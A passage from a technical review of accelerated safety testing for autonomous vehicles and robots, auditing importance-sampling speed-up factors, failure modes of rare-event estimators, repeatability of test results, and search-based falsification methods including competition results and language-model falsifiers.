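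The university's announcement, Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), gives a factor of one thousand in its headline, but its opening sentence gives a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which is a factor of ten thousand. The simulations support the factor of one thousand.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

Uesato and colleagues (2018) built their proposal distribution from records of the system's own training, when it failed more often. They measured the speed-ups for finding a failure and for estimating the failure rate, which differed greatly.

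To find a failure, their program draws a batch of starting states from p and runs the system from the one the neural network rates most dangerous. It repeats this with a new batch until the system fails. They tested five separately trained racing cars and five humanoids. For the median racing car, the program needed 5 runs to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the median humanoid, it needed 33 instead of 110,000. The median acceleration factors were 198 for the cars and 3,100 for the humanoids.

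For the failure rate, they counted the runs needed for a 95% chance that the estimate would be within a factor of three of the true value, which they took from 5 million Monte Carlo runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed from 11,000 to 750 for the car and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These speedups were only 14-fold and 34-fold because an estimate has to cover every dangerous starting state, not just one.

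Even the smaller factor was useful. The Monte Carlo estimate for the humanoid took more runs than training did, while the new method took about a twentieth as many runs as training. Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, which left no basis for choosing among them. The new method quickly eliminated the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

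To illustrate their assumption that weaker versions fail in similar ways to the finished system, Uesato and colleagues write the probability of failure as

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where x is the starting state, θ identifies the version of the system, g describes how difficult the state is, and h describes how failure-prone the version is. If an early version fails a hundred times as often as the final one, it supplies a hundred times as many examples from which to learn g. A mistake about h does no harm, because it only rescales the predictions.

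Real systems do not split so neatly, because training can eliminate one kind of failure and leave another, which changes g as well. Uesato and colleagues saw some of this when they reran every starting state that had caused a failure in training. For the median humanoid, this found a failure after about 10,000 runs, but for one of the five it found nothing, because that humanoid had learned to handle all of its old problems. The neural network did better because it could also identify new poses that resembled the old difficult ones. In case the final system fails in unfamiliar ways, Uesato and colleagues suggest running Monte Carlo alongside the new method, which limits the possible slowdown to a factor of two compared with Monte Carlo alone.

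The method also needs the training records. A developer has them, but a regulator testing a finished product usually would not.

### A much smaller factor for overtaking

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applied NADE to a different situation, in which the car under test is overtaking two vehicles while the rear one may pull out to overtake the front one. Each run lasts up to 20 seconds, with ten decisions a second. For three simulated drivers, Monte Carlo needed between 70 million and 157 million runs to reach a relative half-width of 0.3, so crashes were about as rare as in the highway studies. NADE needed between 1.9 million and 5.7 million runs, only 27 to 36 times fewer.

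Poor surrogates don't seem to be the main reason that testing sped up less for overtaking than for highway driving. Yang and colleagues had averaged three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles, because NADE can miss crashes if it relies on a single unsuitable one. They then developed an adaptive version, which uses early test results to give more weight to the surrogates that best match the car under test. One of the three tested drivers was identical to one of the surrogates, and the adaptive version gave that surrogate 95% of the weight. The speedup factor for this driver rose from 28 to 44, still almost fifty times smaller than the 2,100 for highway driving. Something about overtaking must make testing harder to speed up, perhaps because the danger builds up over many small accelerations, each of which adds another ratio to the importance weight.

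### The 2026 assessment of Autoware

The Michigan group's most recent large test does not measure a speed-up. In Part II of their behavioural safety assessment, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. They report the crash rate they first published in May 2025.

One of the assessment's two components, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test for humans. It covers 14 skills, with 33 to 99 cases for each, and concentrates on cases that would require unusually hard braking. The car attempts every case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once. Autoware passed six skills, including responding to cut-ins and to pedestrians at crosswalks. It failed the other eight, and collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. This percentage is unweighted, so it is not a crash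 rate for ordinary driving.

The Driving Intelligence Test uses NADE to estimate a crash rate. Its simulated Mcity has junctions and roundabouts, and its simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 recorded in Michigan. Over about 3,500 laps, which took about 936 hours on cloud servers, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate.

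Autoware crashes so often that it hardly needs accelerated testing. Monte Carlo reaches a relative half-width of 0.3 after about 30 crashes at 90% confidence, the level the Michigan group's highway studies use. Autoware would need about 10,000 miles to crash that many times, or roughly 330 hours at the test's speed limit of 30 miles an hour. NADE may still have saved time, but this result can't show that it was thousands of times faster.

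The test was more useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after replanning its path around a vehicle that had edged in. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. When Autoware had the right of way, it also would not slow down for an aggressive driver, which led to several crashes.

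The result also shows how much a crash rate depends on the simulated traffic. In the 2023 track tests at Mcity, a Monte Carlo baseline of 21 million tests implies about 1.4 crashes per million tests. The later rate for Autoware, in crashes per mile, is about two thousand times that number. The 2023 tests simulated traffic with simplified driving formulas, while the later ones used simulated drivers who sometimes overlook other vehicles. The software version and the route had also changed, and a test is not exactly a mile.

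Liu and colleagues also tried the method on real cars at Mcity. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases in two of the skill tests. Ten cases are enough to show that the equipment works, but too few to reliably estimate how often the car would crash.

### Auditing the factors

The table lists the main measurements. The failure-rate estimates from Uesato and colleagues are within a factor of three at 95% confidence, and the others have a relative half-width of 0.3.

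| Study and system under test | Aim | Monte Carlo runs | Runs with the new method | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, racing car | First failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Same study, humanoid | First failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Same study, racing car | Failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Same study, humanoid | Failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021, rule-based driver | Failure rate | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
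| Same study, learned driver | Failure rate | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023, 400 m of two-lane highway | Failure rate | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Same study, 25 km trips | Failure rate | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Same study, real car on highway track | Failure rate | 25 million (not driven) | 156 | 160,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, overtaking, NADE | Failure rate | 70–157 million | 1.9–5.7 million | 27–36 |
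| Same study, adaptive version | Failure rate | 70–157 million | 1.5–3.7 million | 43–46 |

None of these factors includes all the work of building the proposal distribution, q. Uesato and colleagues report the training time separately for their failure searches. For the racing car, finding a crash took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, but training the neural network took another 5 minutes, so the whole process was 27 times faster. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, and training took 70 minutes. That makes the whole process 61 times faster, compared with a factor of 3,100 when counting only runs.

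In the 2021 highway study, preparation took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. The tests ran on 500 processor cores, where Monte Carlo took 19 hours for the rule-based driver and NADE took a little over 3 minutes, making NADE about 350 times faster. Including the preparation time reduces this to about 50 times, but that overstates the effect of preparation, which used far less computing power than the tests and was used to test both drivers.

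The 2023 method takes much more computation to prepare. Training its network took 500 cores, and each round used 60,000 steps of simulated driving. At 30 metres a second, a 400-metre test run lasts about 130 steps, so one round used at least as much driving as 450 test runs. About 200 rounds would match the 91,000 runs in the test. A developer who tests many releases can spread this computation across them, provided that the trained traffic still suits each new release. For a single test, the total should include all of the training computation.

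The acceleration factor depends heavily on how rare failures are, because rarer failures take more Monte Carlo runs to measure. If two systems each take 90,000 runs to assess with importance sampling, but one fails a tenth as often, its acceleration factor is ten times larger even though the tester still has to do 90,000 runs. Anyone planning a test should therefore look first at the number of runs still needed. In the overtaking study, that number was more than a million, which is practical in a fast simulator but far too large for a track.

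The tested drivers were also fairly simple. The safest one in the 2021 study crashed about a third as often as human drivers do on highways. None of the studies measured the factor for a commercial robotaxi, and it is hard to predict. Rarer crashes would raise the factor by lengthening the Monte Carlo baseline, but a very good driver may crash only in unusual situations that a simple surrogate does not classify as dangerous, which would lower it. The track tests and the 2026 assessment also gave Autoware the positions of other vehicles directly, so their crash rates exclude crashes caused by failing to detect a vehicle.

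Finally, plain Monte Carlo is the weakest reasonable baseline. Rerunning old training failures takes almost no extra effort, and for the median humanoid it was about 11 times faster than random testing. Compared with those reruns, the neural network's speedup falls from a factor of 3,100 to about 300. Yang and colleagues compared their adaptive method with both Monte Carlo and NADE, and it needed 22% to 38% fewer runs than NADE. A company that already uses importance sampling should expect an improvement closer to that size from a newer version.

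## When does importance sampling give a wrong or unrepeatable answer?

A test can stop with a small relative half-width and still give a badly wrong estimate. The worst case is when the proposal distribution, q, almost never produces one important kind of failure.

### A missed failure region

The robot from the earlier example falls whenever a standard normal sideways push exceeds 4. Suppose it also falls whenever the push is below −3.6. The tester knows only about the falls above 4 and centres q on 4, as before.

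In ordinary use, a push exceeds 4 with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and is below −3.6 with probability 1.59 × 10⁻⁴, so the true failure rate is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 runs, the tester has seen about 500 falls, all from pushes above 4, and gets an estimate near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about a sixth of the true rate. The relative half-width is about 0.13, well inside the usual threshold of 0.3, so this check doesn't reveal the error.

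The estimate is still unbiased, because q is above zero everywhere. But q produces a push below −3.6 only about once in 68 trillion runs, and each such push has a weight of more than five billion. A single one among 1,000 runs would raise the estimated probability above five million. Averaged over all possible tests, these impossibly high estimates exactly offset the low ones, but in practice no tester will ever see one.

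Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the robot falls above γ or below −kγ and the tester centres q on γ. In the example, γ = 4 and k = 0.9. As γ grows, failures become rarer and the true relative variance grows exponentially. If the number of runs grows only as a power of γ, the estimate approaches the probability of falls above γ alone. The error computed from the runs also stays modest with high probability.

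Mixing some ordinary scenarios into q, as Hesterberg proposed, gives only limited protection. The table compares four proposals for the two-sided robot.

| Proposal | Most likely estimate after 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pushes (Monte Carlo) | 0 | 520,000 |
| Centred on 4 | about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 90% centred on 4, 10% ordinary pushes | about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 million |
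| Half centred on 4, half on −3.6 | about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 630 |

The safeguard caps every weight at 10, which removes the absurd estimates. But a fall on the weak side still occurs only once in about 63,000 runs, so a test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it.

### Dominating points

The last proposal in the table works because it has a centre for each kind of failure. Arief and colleagues make this precise with the idea of dominating points. If a scenario consists of several independent standard normal variables and the tester centres q on a point a, the weight of scenario x is

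w(x) = exp(−|a|²/2 − a·(x − a)).

A plane passes through a at right angles to the line from the average scenario to a. For a failure on or beyond this plane, a·(x − a) is zero or positive, so the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2), but a failure on the near side can have an enormous weight. The dominating points are the smallest set of failures for which every other failure lies on or beyond such a plane through at least one of them. Each is typically the most likely failure in its own region. The two-sided robot has two, at 4 and −3.6, while a convex failure region has only one.

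Under mild conditions, a mixture of normal distributions centred on all the dominating points is efficient, meaning that the number of runs it needs grows only slowly as failures become rarer. Leaving out even one of these points can remove this guarantee.

Automatic methods can miss dominating points. Arief and colleagues tested several methods on a two-variable problem with two dominating points and failure rates as low as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method, restricted to a single normal distribution, found only one of the points and estimated about half the true rate, yet its estimated relative error was below 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting underestimated the rate by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method performed well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but someone testing a black-box system doesn't know that two is the right number.

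### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues' remedy, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), gives up on estimating the failure rate directly and computes an upper bound. It relies on a geometric assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. The tester measures every variable so that larger values are more extreme, and assumes that making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe. The method then works as follows:

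1. Run the system on a first batch of scenarios from any method that produces plenty of failures, such as cross-entropy, and label each one safe or failed.
2. Mark out the scenarios that must be safe. If a tested scenario was safe, the assumption implies that every scenario at most as extreme in all variables is safe too.
3. Train a neural network to predict failure, then make it more cautious until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the region from step 2. The predicted failure region now contains every real failure.
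4. Find the dominating points of the predicted region by numerical optimisation, and draw scenarios from a mixture of normal distributions centred on them.
5. Compute the weighted share of draws that land in the predicted region. Apart from sampling error, this is an upper bound on the failure rate.

The last step needs no further runs of the system, because the network classifies each draw as a failure or not. If the network is poorly trained, the upper bound will be too high but still valid. The tester can get a lower bound in a similar way, from scenarios at least as extreme as a known failure.

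Using the network reduces the number of dominating points. The simpler method, which treats everything outside the region from step 2 as a failure, creates many unnecessary ones because that region has a jagged edge. In the driving experiment, the simpler method had 5,644 dominating points and the network version had 42.

In that experiment, a simulated self-driving car follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The driver changes speed at random every four seconds, so each scenario has 15 variables. The car uses a standard car-following formula, and Arief and colleagues made crashes rarer by letting it brake harder. With 10,000 runs, Monte Carlo produced no crashes. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds were much closer together than those of the simple version. The single-normal cross-entropy method and splitting gave steady estimates, but they were lower than those from more flexible methods.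 Arief and colleagues infer that these estimates were too low, although nobody knows the true rate.

They calculate that about 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the car's crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ when it can brake at only 2 m/s². Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. The sampling error they give, about 1%, applies to the bound on the crash rate. The gap between that bound and the true crash rate depends on how well the network has learned the failure region, and it could be far larger.

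The guarantee also depends on the geometric assumption. It appeared to hold when Arief and colleagues plotted crashes for pairs of the driver's first five actions. It is doubtful for walking robots, because a stronger push does not necessarily make a robot more likely to fall, as Capito, Castillo and Weng note. The original method also requires normally distributed variables. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory of dominating points to most distributions without heavy tails.

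### The number of runs a proposal needs

The variance can also be very large even when the estimate is almost always accurate. If the robot's second weakness began at −8 instead of −3.6, it would account for only about one fall in 50 billion. By the variance formula, a proposal centred on 4 would then need 28 trillion runs for a 10% relative standard error. But 450 runs would almost always give an answer about as accurate as before, because the falls they miss are so rare.

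Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a measure that avoids this problem. They prove that the number of runs needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the target:

D = Σ t(x) ln[t(x)/q(x)].

Here t is the target distribution. For a general average, t is the nominal distribution, p. For a rare event, t is p restricted to failures, which is the distribution of failures in ordinary use. Rare events need this different target because an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error when the true failure rate is one in a million, but is useless. Restricting the target to failures gives the number of runs needed to bring the ratio of the estimate to the true rate close to 1.

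Plain Monte Carlo, where q equals p, provides a simple check of the rule. D is then ln(1/ε), where ε is the failure rate, so e^D is 1/ε, the number of runs for one expected failure. For the one-sided robot with q centred on 4, D is about 1.46 and e^D is about 4. The estimate starts to be roughly right at about e^D runs, and a precision of 10% takes more. The rule is only approximate when the logarithm of the weight varies widely between failures.

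*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows when the estimate converges on the true failure rate over a series of ever harder problems. It converges if and only if, for typical failures in ordinary use, the failure's weight divided by nε shrinks to zero, where n is the number of runs. For the one-sided robot after 1,000 runs, this ratio is at most about 0.01. For the two-sided robot, five out of six ordinary falls happen on the neglected side, and their ratio is more than 10¹⁰. The paper also proves that seeing many failures is necessary but not sufficient for convergence, which explains how 500 falls on one side can give the wrong answer.

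Their formulas for normal distributions show that the rarer the failure, the more precisely the tester must know the direction of the most likely failures. Suppose the robot falls when the sideways part of a push exceeds 4, but the tester's proposal is centered on pushes 30 degrees away from that direction. Even with the best average strength at that angle, D rises by about 2.2, so the test needs roughly nine times as many runs. If the robot falls only when the sideways part exceeds 8, the same 30-degree error multiplies the number of runs needed by about 3,800.

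### Why long runs are fragile

The same rule quantifies the instability of importance sampling on long drives. If K independent choices each contribute a divergence d, the test needs about e^(Kd) runs.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with 100 coin tosses. The target coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the tester samples with a fair coin. The divergence is 0.082 per toss, so D is 8.2 for the whole run and e^D is about 3,700. With 1,000 tosses, e^D would be more than 10³⁵.

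A run with 50 heads, the most common result for the fair coin, has a weight of about 0.00016, while a run with 70 heads has a weight of about 3,700. The fair coin gives 70 or more heads only about once in 25,000 runs. The weights should average 1, but nearly all of that average comes from runs the tester rarely sees. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy, and NADE limits it by altering very few choices.

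Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the usual check for degeneracy, waiting until the estimated variance is small, is unsound in principle. For any tolerance, the check will very probably pass within a fixed number of runs, however bad the proposal is. Their upper bound on that number is astronomically large, so the theorem does not establish how soon the check becomes misleading in practice. But in the example with 100 tosses, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a million runs, even when the actual error was large.

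Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, and continuing to sample until the average of this ratio over repeated tests is below about 0.01. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses a related measure, the "effective sample size", which falls towards 1 as a few runs dominate the total weight. Both measures are calculated only from scenarios the tester has drawn, so they can reveal uneven weights among those scenarios but not a region the tester has never reached. After 2,000 runs on the two-sided robot, the largest weight among the falls is about 0.5% of their total, so the first check passes even though the estimate is six times too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample.

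### Repeating the same test

A regulator also needs two laboratories to get similar results when they test the same car. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) ran the published NADE program 100 times on one simulated car and got 100 different crash rates. They then tested two other driving programs, which were generally worse. The longest test took nearly 90,000 runs for the original car but about 4,000 for one of the other programs.

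Any random test that reports many decimal places will rarely give the same number twice, so how far apart the 100 estimates are matters more than the fact that they all differ. The varying length of the tests is a more practical problem, because a laboratory cannot predict the cost, and it can also affect accuracy. A test that stops once the half-width looks small is most likely to stop early if it has not yet drawn a failure with a large weight, and its estimate is then probably too low.

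Capito and colleagues also tested Rabbit, a simulated two-legged robot that walks in a plane, with pushes of varying strength and frequency. One walking controller used a physical model and the other used reinforcement learning. They tested each controller 35 times, stopping each test at a relative half-width of 0.13, and compared every result for one with every result for the other. The learned controller appeared safer in 35 of the 1,225 comparisons, or about 3%, and the model-based controller appeared safer in the rest. Nobody knows the true fall rates, so it isn't certain that these 35 rankings are the wrong ones. One stray estimate could account for all 35, since each estimate appears in 35 comparisons.

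Their remedy is to round the estimates. The organisation in charge divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, starting from a random point that it shares with every laboratory. Each laboratory reports the midpoint of the interval containing its estimate. If two estimates differ by d, and d is less than the interval width α, the laboratories report the same number with probability 1 − d/α. They also use Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem to fix the number of runs in advance. With 10,939 runs per test, all 35 repeats for each Rabbit controller gave the same answer, and the learned controller had the higher estimated risk.

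However, the intervals in the Rabbit test were about 0.29 wide. Capito and colleagues assumed that neither controller would fall in more than 35% of tests, so the rounded fall rate could take only two or three values. Such coarse rounding can hide a real difference between two controllers, or turn a tiny one into a difference of 0.29 if their rates are on opposite sides of a boundary between intervals.

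There is also a gap in the proof. Capito and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance of a large error. If n independent results all lie between 0 and b, the chance that their average is wrong by τ or more is at most

2 exp(−2nτ²/b²).

Hoeffding's inequality applies to weighted samples only if the tester knows a limit on the weights, b, and includes it in the formula. For plain passes and failures, b is 1, and Capito and colleagues use this value. But a weighted failure can count for more than 1, so b has to be the largest possible weight of a failure. If that is 10, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many runs.

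Capito and colleagues allowed absolute errors of 0.1 for a simulated pendulum and 0.2 for Rabbit, which are far too large for crash rates. The learned driver in the 2021 NADE study crashed about once in six million ordinary runs, so a laboratory could report a crash rate of zero without doing any tests and be well within 0.1 of the truth. Capito and colleagues could not apply their method to NADE because they could not determine its nominal distribution from the published code.

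Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, used the limit on the weights in Hoeffding's inequality and applied a new version of the rounding method to NADE. They report that 95 of 100 pairs of tests gave identical answers, all within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the reference crash rate. That is about 3% of the rate, which would be precise enough to be useful. The longest test took about 1/600 as many runs as the longest original test, or roughly 150 runs if the longest original test was the one with nearly 90,000.

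This saving is doubtful. Weng and colleagues' stopping rule instead uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for the observed variance. One of its terms should be proportional to the largest possible weighted result, but they square that number. They set it at 0.0001, so squaring makes the term 10,000 times too small. With their settings, the squared term allows a test to stop after about 42 runs, whereas the correct term requires at least 412,000. Replacing 0.0001 with the largest weighted result they observed, about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, would reduce the correct requirement to about 1,400 runs, but a failure that has not yet appeared could have a larger weighted result.

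A sample of 150 runs also seems far too small to measure a crash rate to within 3%. In the 2021 study, the learned driver crashed in 4.6% of NADE runs, and at that rate 150 runs would contain about seven crashes.

### When the nominal distribution is wrong

Repeated tests can give consistent but wrong estimates if the nominal distribution, p, poorly describes ordinary use, because reweighting cannot correct for that. Arief and colleagues state that a tester using Deep-PrAE needs to know the distribution of the system's inputs, but nothing about its internals.

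Small errors in p can cause large errors in the predicted failure rate because failures come from the tails of p. If the standard deviation of real pushes is 1.1 instead of the assumed 1, the one-sided robot falls 4.4 times as often as the test predicts. A sturdier robot that falls only when a push exceeds 5 would fall almost ten times as often as predicted.

Recorded data may not reveal the problem. Suppose one push in 1,000 comes from a rougher source, such as a running child, whose pushes have a standard deviation of 3. The robot then falls nearly four times as often as it would with ordinary pushes alone. A tester who records 500 pushes has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the rough ones, and will probably fit a model without them.

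If p is within a factor of two of the truth for every scenario that leads to failure, the failure rate computed from p is also within a factor of two of the truth. But testers have the least data on those scenarios. If better data arrive later, they can reweight the old runs with the new p, provided that q covered the scenarios that are more likely under the new p.

A standards body could avoid some of the argument by prescribing p, and Capito and colleagues expect regulators to do so. All manufacturers would then face the same test, but the choice of p could still determine which car ranks highest. If one car tends to crash when others cut in and another tends to crash on wet roads, their ranking depends on how much weight p gives to cut-ins and wet roads.

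A regulator of autonomous vehicles can at least start from large recordings of human drivers, but there is no equivalent for walking robots. Capito and colleagues found no testing standard that specified how often a robot should expect each kind of push, so they assumed a truncated normal distribution. Weng and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested how well a humanoid robot follows walking commands, and left finding a more representative distribution to future research.

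## Do search methods find failures faster than random testing?

Search methods often find failures faster than random testing, but the advantage ranges from nothing to a factor of thousands, and some search programs do worse. The aim here is falsification, so a search program needs no importance weights. It does need guidance, because a plain "pass" after each safe run doesn't indicate which scenario to try next.

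### Turning a safety rule into a score

The usual guide is a robustness score, which measures how close a run came to breaking the rule. Engineers often write the rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Suppose a car must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead for the first 20 seconds of a run. In STL, this is

G[0,20] (d ≥ 2v),

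where d is the gap in metres, v is the car's speed in metres per second, and G means "at every moment in the interval". The score is the smallest margin during the run:

ρ = min [d(t) − 2v(t)] over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20.

At 25 metres per second, the car needs a gap of 50 metres. If its smallest gap at that speed is 53 metres, the score is +3. If the gap shrinks to 46 metres, the score is −4, and a negative score means the car has broken the rule.

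More complicated rules combine such margins. In the standard definition, which Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out, "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "not" reverses the sign, so "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually", written F, takes the maximum. A fairer following rule might allow the car three seconds to recover after another driver cuts in:

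G[0,20] F[0,3] (d ≥ 2v).

Its score is calculated by finding the largest margin in the three seconds after each moment t, then taking the smallest of those values. A car that restores its gap two seconds after a cut-in breaks the first rule but satisfies this one.

The score is useful because it separates near misses from safe runs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car with an automatic transmission, and the car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The tester chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the time limit and scores about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and scores −0.2. A pass-or-fail test would give the first run the same result as a run in which the car never moved.

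Falsification then becomes an optimisation problem, in which a program searches for the scenario with the lowest score and stops when a score falls below zero. Most programs search without derivatives, because the system is a black box and the minimums and maximums in the score mean it is not smooth. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then runs a scenario whose predicted score is low or very uncertain. Evolutionary search runs a batch of scenarios, keeps the lowest-scoring ones, and varies them at random. Reinforcement learning trains an adversarial policy that picks disturbances one at a time during the run and receives more reward as the system gets closer to failure.

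### The falsification competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition that tests verification software on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight programs with uniform random testing, which draws every input evenly from its allowed range. Each program gets ten trials per rule, each with up to 1,500 simulated runs. Success rates alone don't distinguish the programs well. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) reports that the 2024 entrants had nearly the same success rates but needed very different numbers of runs.

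The results of CRLFal, a reinforcement learning program that first entered in 2026, show when search is worth using. The table compares it with random testing when both use inputs that change in steps. CRLFal learns as it searches, so its counts include its training, and it stops after 100 runs. Most of the rules concern the simulated transmission, but the third from last concerns a line of five cars in which the tester controls the lead car.

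| Rule | Average runs, random | Average runs, CRLFal | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in third gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 1.5 | 13 | 0.1 |
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 18.8 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| Stay in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 20.5 | 40.7 | 0.5 |
| Spacing rule for the five cars (CC5) | 37.4 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 | 472 | 53 | 9 |
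| Speed below 120 for 20 s | none in 15,000 | 30.7 | probably over 160 |

The last factor comes from the zero-failure formula. Random testing found no violation in 15,000 runs, which implies at 95% confidence that it would need more than 5,000 runs on average to find one. CRLFal beat random testing on 13 of the 16 rules it attempted. It lost on three, all of which random testing broke within about 20 runs. When failures are that common, random testing succeeds before a learning program can learn much.

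Some entrants did worse than random testing on harder rules too. Random testing broke the rule about staying below 50 in all ten trials, while the Bayesian optimisation program Ψ-TaLiRo broke it in six and needed an average of 782 runs when it succeeded. The comparison is unfair to Ψ-TaLiRo because it shared one budget of 1,500 runs among all the transmission rules. However, its successes after 10 or 20 runs can't be credited to optimisation, because it samples 100 scenarios before its model starts to guide the search.

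The competition's averages leave out unsuccessful trials, so they can understate how many runs it takes to find a failure. With a freer choice of input shape, random testing broke the first-gear rule in one trial out of ten, after 923 runs. Including the nine trials that used up their budgets, that is one failure in about 14,400 runs, compared with 20.5 runs in the table for the same car and rule. Changing the form of the inputs made failures about 700 times as common, a larger effect than most of the differences between search programs.

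Run counts can also leave out training. Corso and colleagues report in their survey that, after training, the most successful program in the 2019 competition needed only one run on some problems.

Language models can find some failures on the first attempt without any training on the problem. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini the rule, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of its last ten attempts. The model matched or beat the best 2025 competition entrant on 14 of 21 rules, and on six rules its first suggestion succeeded in every trial. Breaking the speed limit of 120 requires only knowledge of what a throttle does. When the team hid the names and the rule from a smaller model, leaving only numbers and scores, the average number of runs rose from 1.4 to 25.2, and one trial in ten found no failure.

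This kind of knowledge doesn't transfer to every problem. On a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, GPT-5 mini found a failure in one of ten trials of up to 100 runs each, while random testing found one in every trial and needed an average of 39 runs. GPT-5 mini also took about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission problems, and a tester with a fast simulator could do many random runs in that time.

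These results don't give failure rates for ordinary use, because uniform inputs don't represent ordinary driving. One program, Part-X, estimates bounds on the share of the input space that breaks each rule, but even these are hard to get right. For the second-gear rule with stepped inputs, its 95% upper bound was zero, although it had found violations in all ten trials. Random testing broke that rule about once in 74 runs, which suggests a share of more than 1%.

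### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST), which Ritchie Lee and colleagues first used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, searches for the most likely failure instead of just any failure. It trains an adversarial policy with a reward that depends on the nominal distribution, p. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, use this version:

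- At each step before the end, the policy receives log p(a), where a is the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives 0.
- If the run ends safely, it receives −α − c·d, where d is the smallest distance to another vehicle during the run, and α and c are positive numbers that the tester sets.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the disturbances are independent, the total reward for a failing run is therefore the log-probability of its whole sequence of disturbances, apart from the final step, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one.

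The penalty α for ending safely has to be large enough that a crash scores higher than a safe run. If the likeliest crash has a log-probability of −20 and an uneventful run has −5, α must be more than 15. But a large α can lead to a policy that produces any crash, however unlikely. In Warner and colleagues' tuning runs, α = 500 gave collisions in 45% of runs, with an average log-probability of −2,465. Raising α to 10,000 gave collisions in 96%, but the average fell to −5,360.

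### Diffusion-based failure sampling

AST looks for one peak. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) tries to reproduce the whole range of failures in proportion to their probability under p. That target is also the ideal proposal for importance sampling when outcomes are deterministic. DiFS approximates it with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates examples by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. The method works as follows:

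1. Draw a batch of scenarios from p, run them, and record their robustness scores.
2. Keep the least safe runs, for example the worst 30%.
3. Retrain the generator on those runs, giving it each run's score as an extra input.
4. Ask the generator for new scenarios with low scores, run them, and repeat from step 2 until the batch reaches real failures.

This resembles the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent several separate failure regions without the tester specifying how many there are. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested the diffusion model on five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. Its samples matched the true distribution of failures more closely than those of the methods they compared it with. On a toy problem, giving the generator the scores cut the number of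 rounds from about eight to four.

### A commercial truck planner

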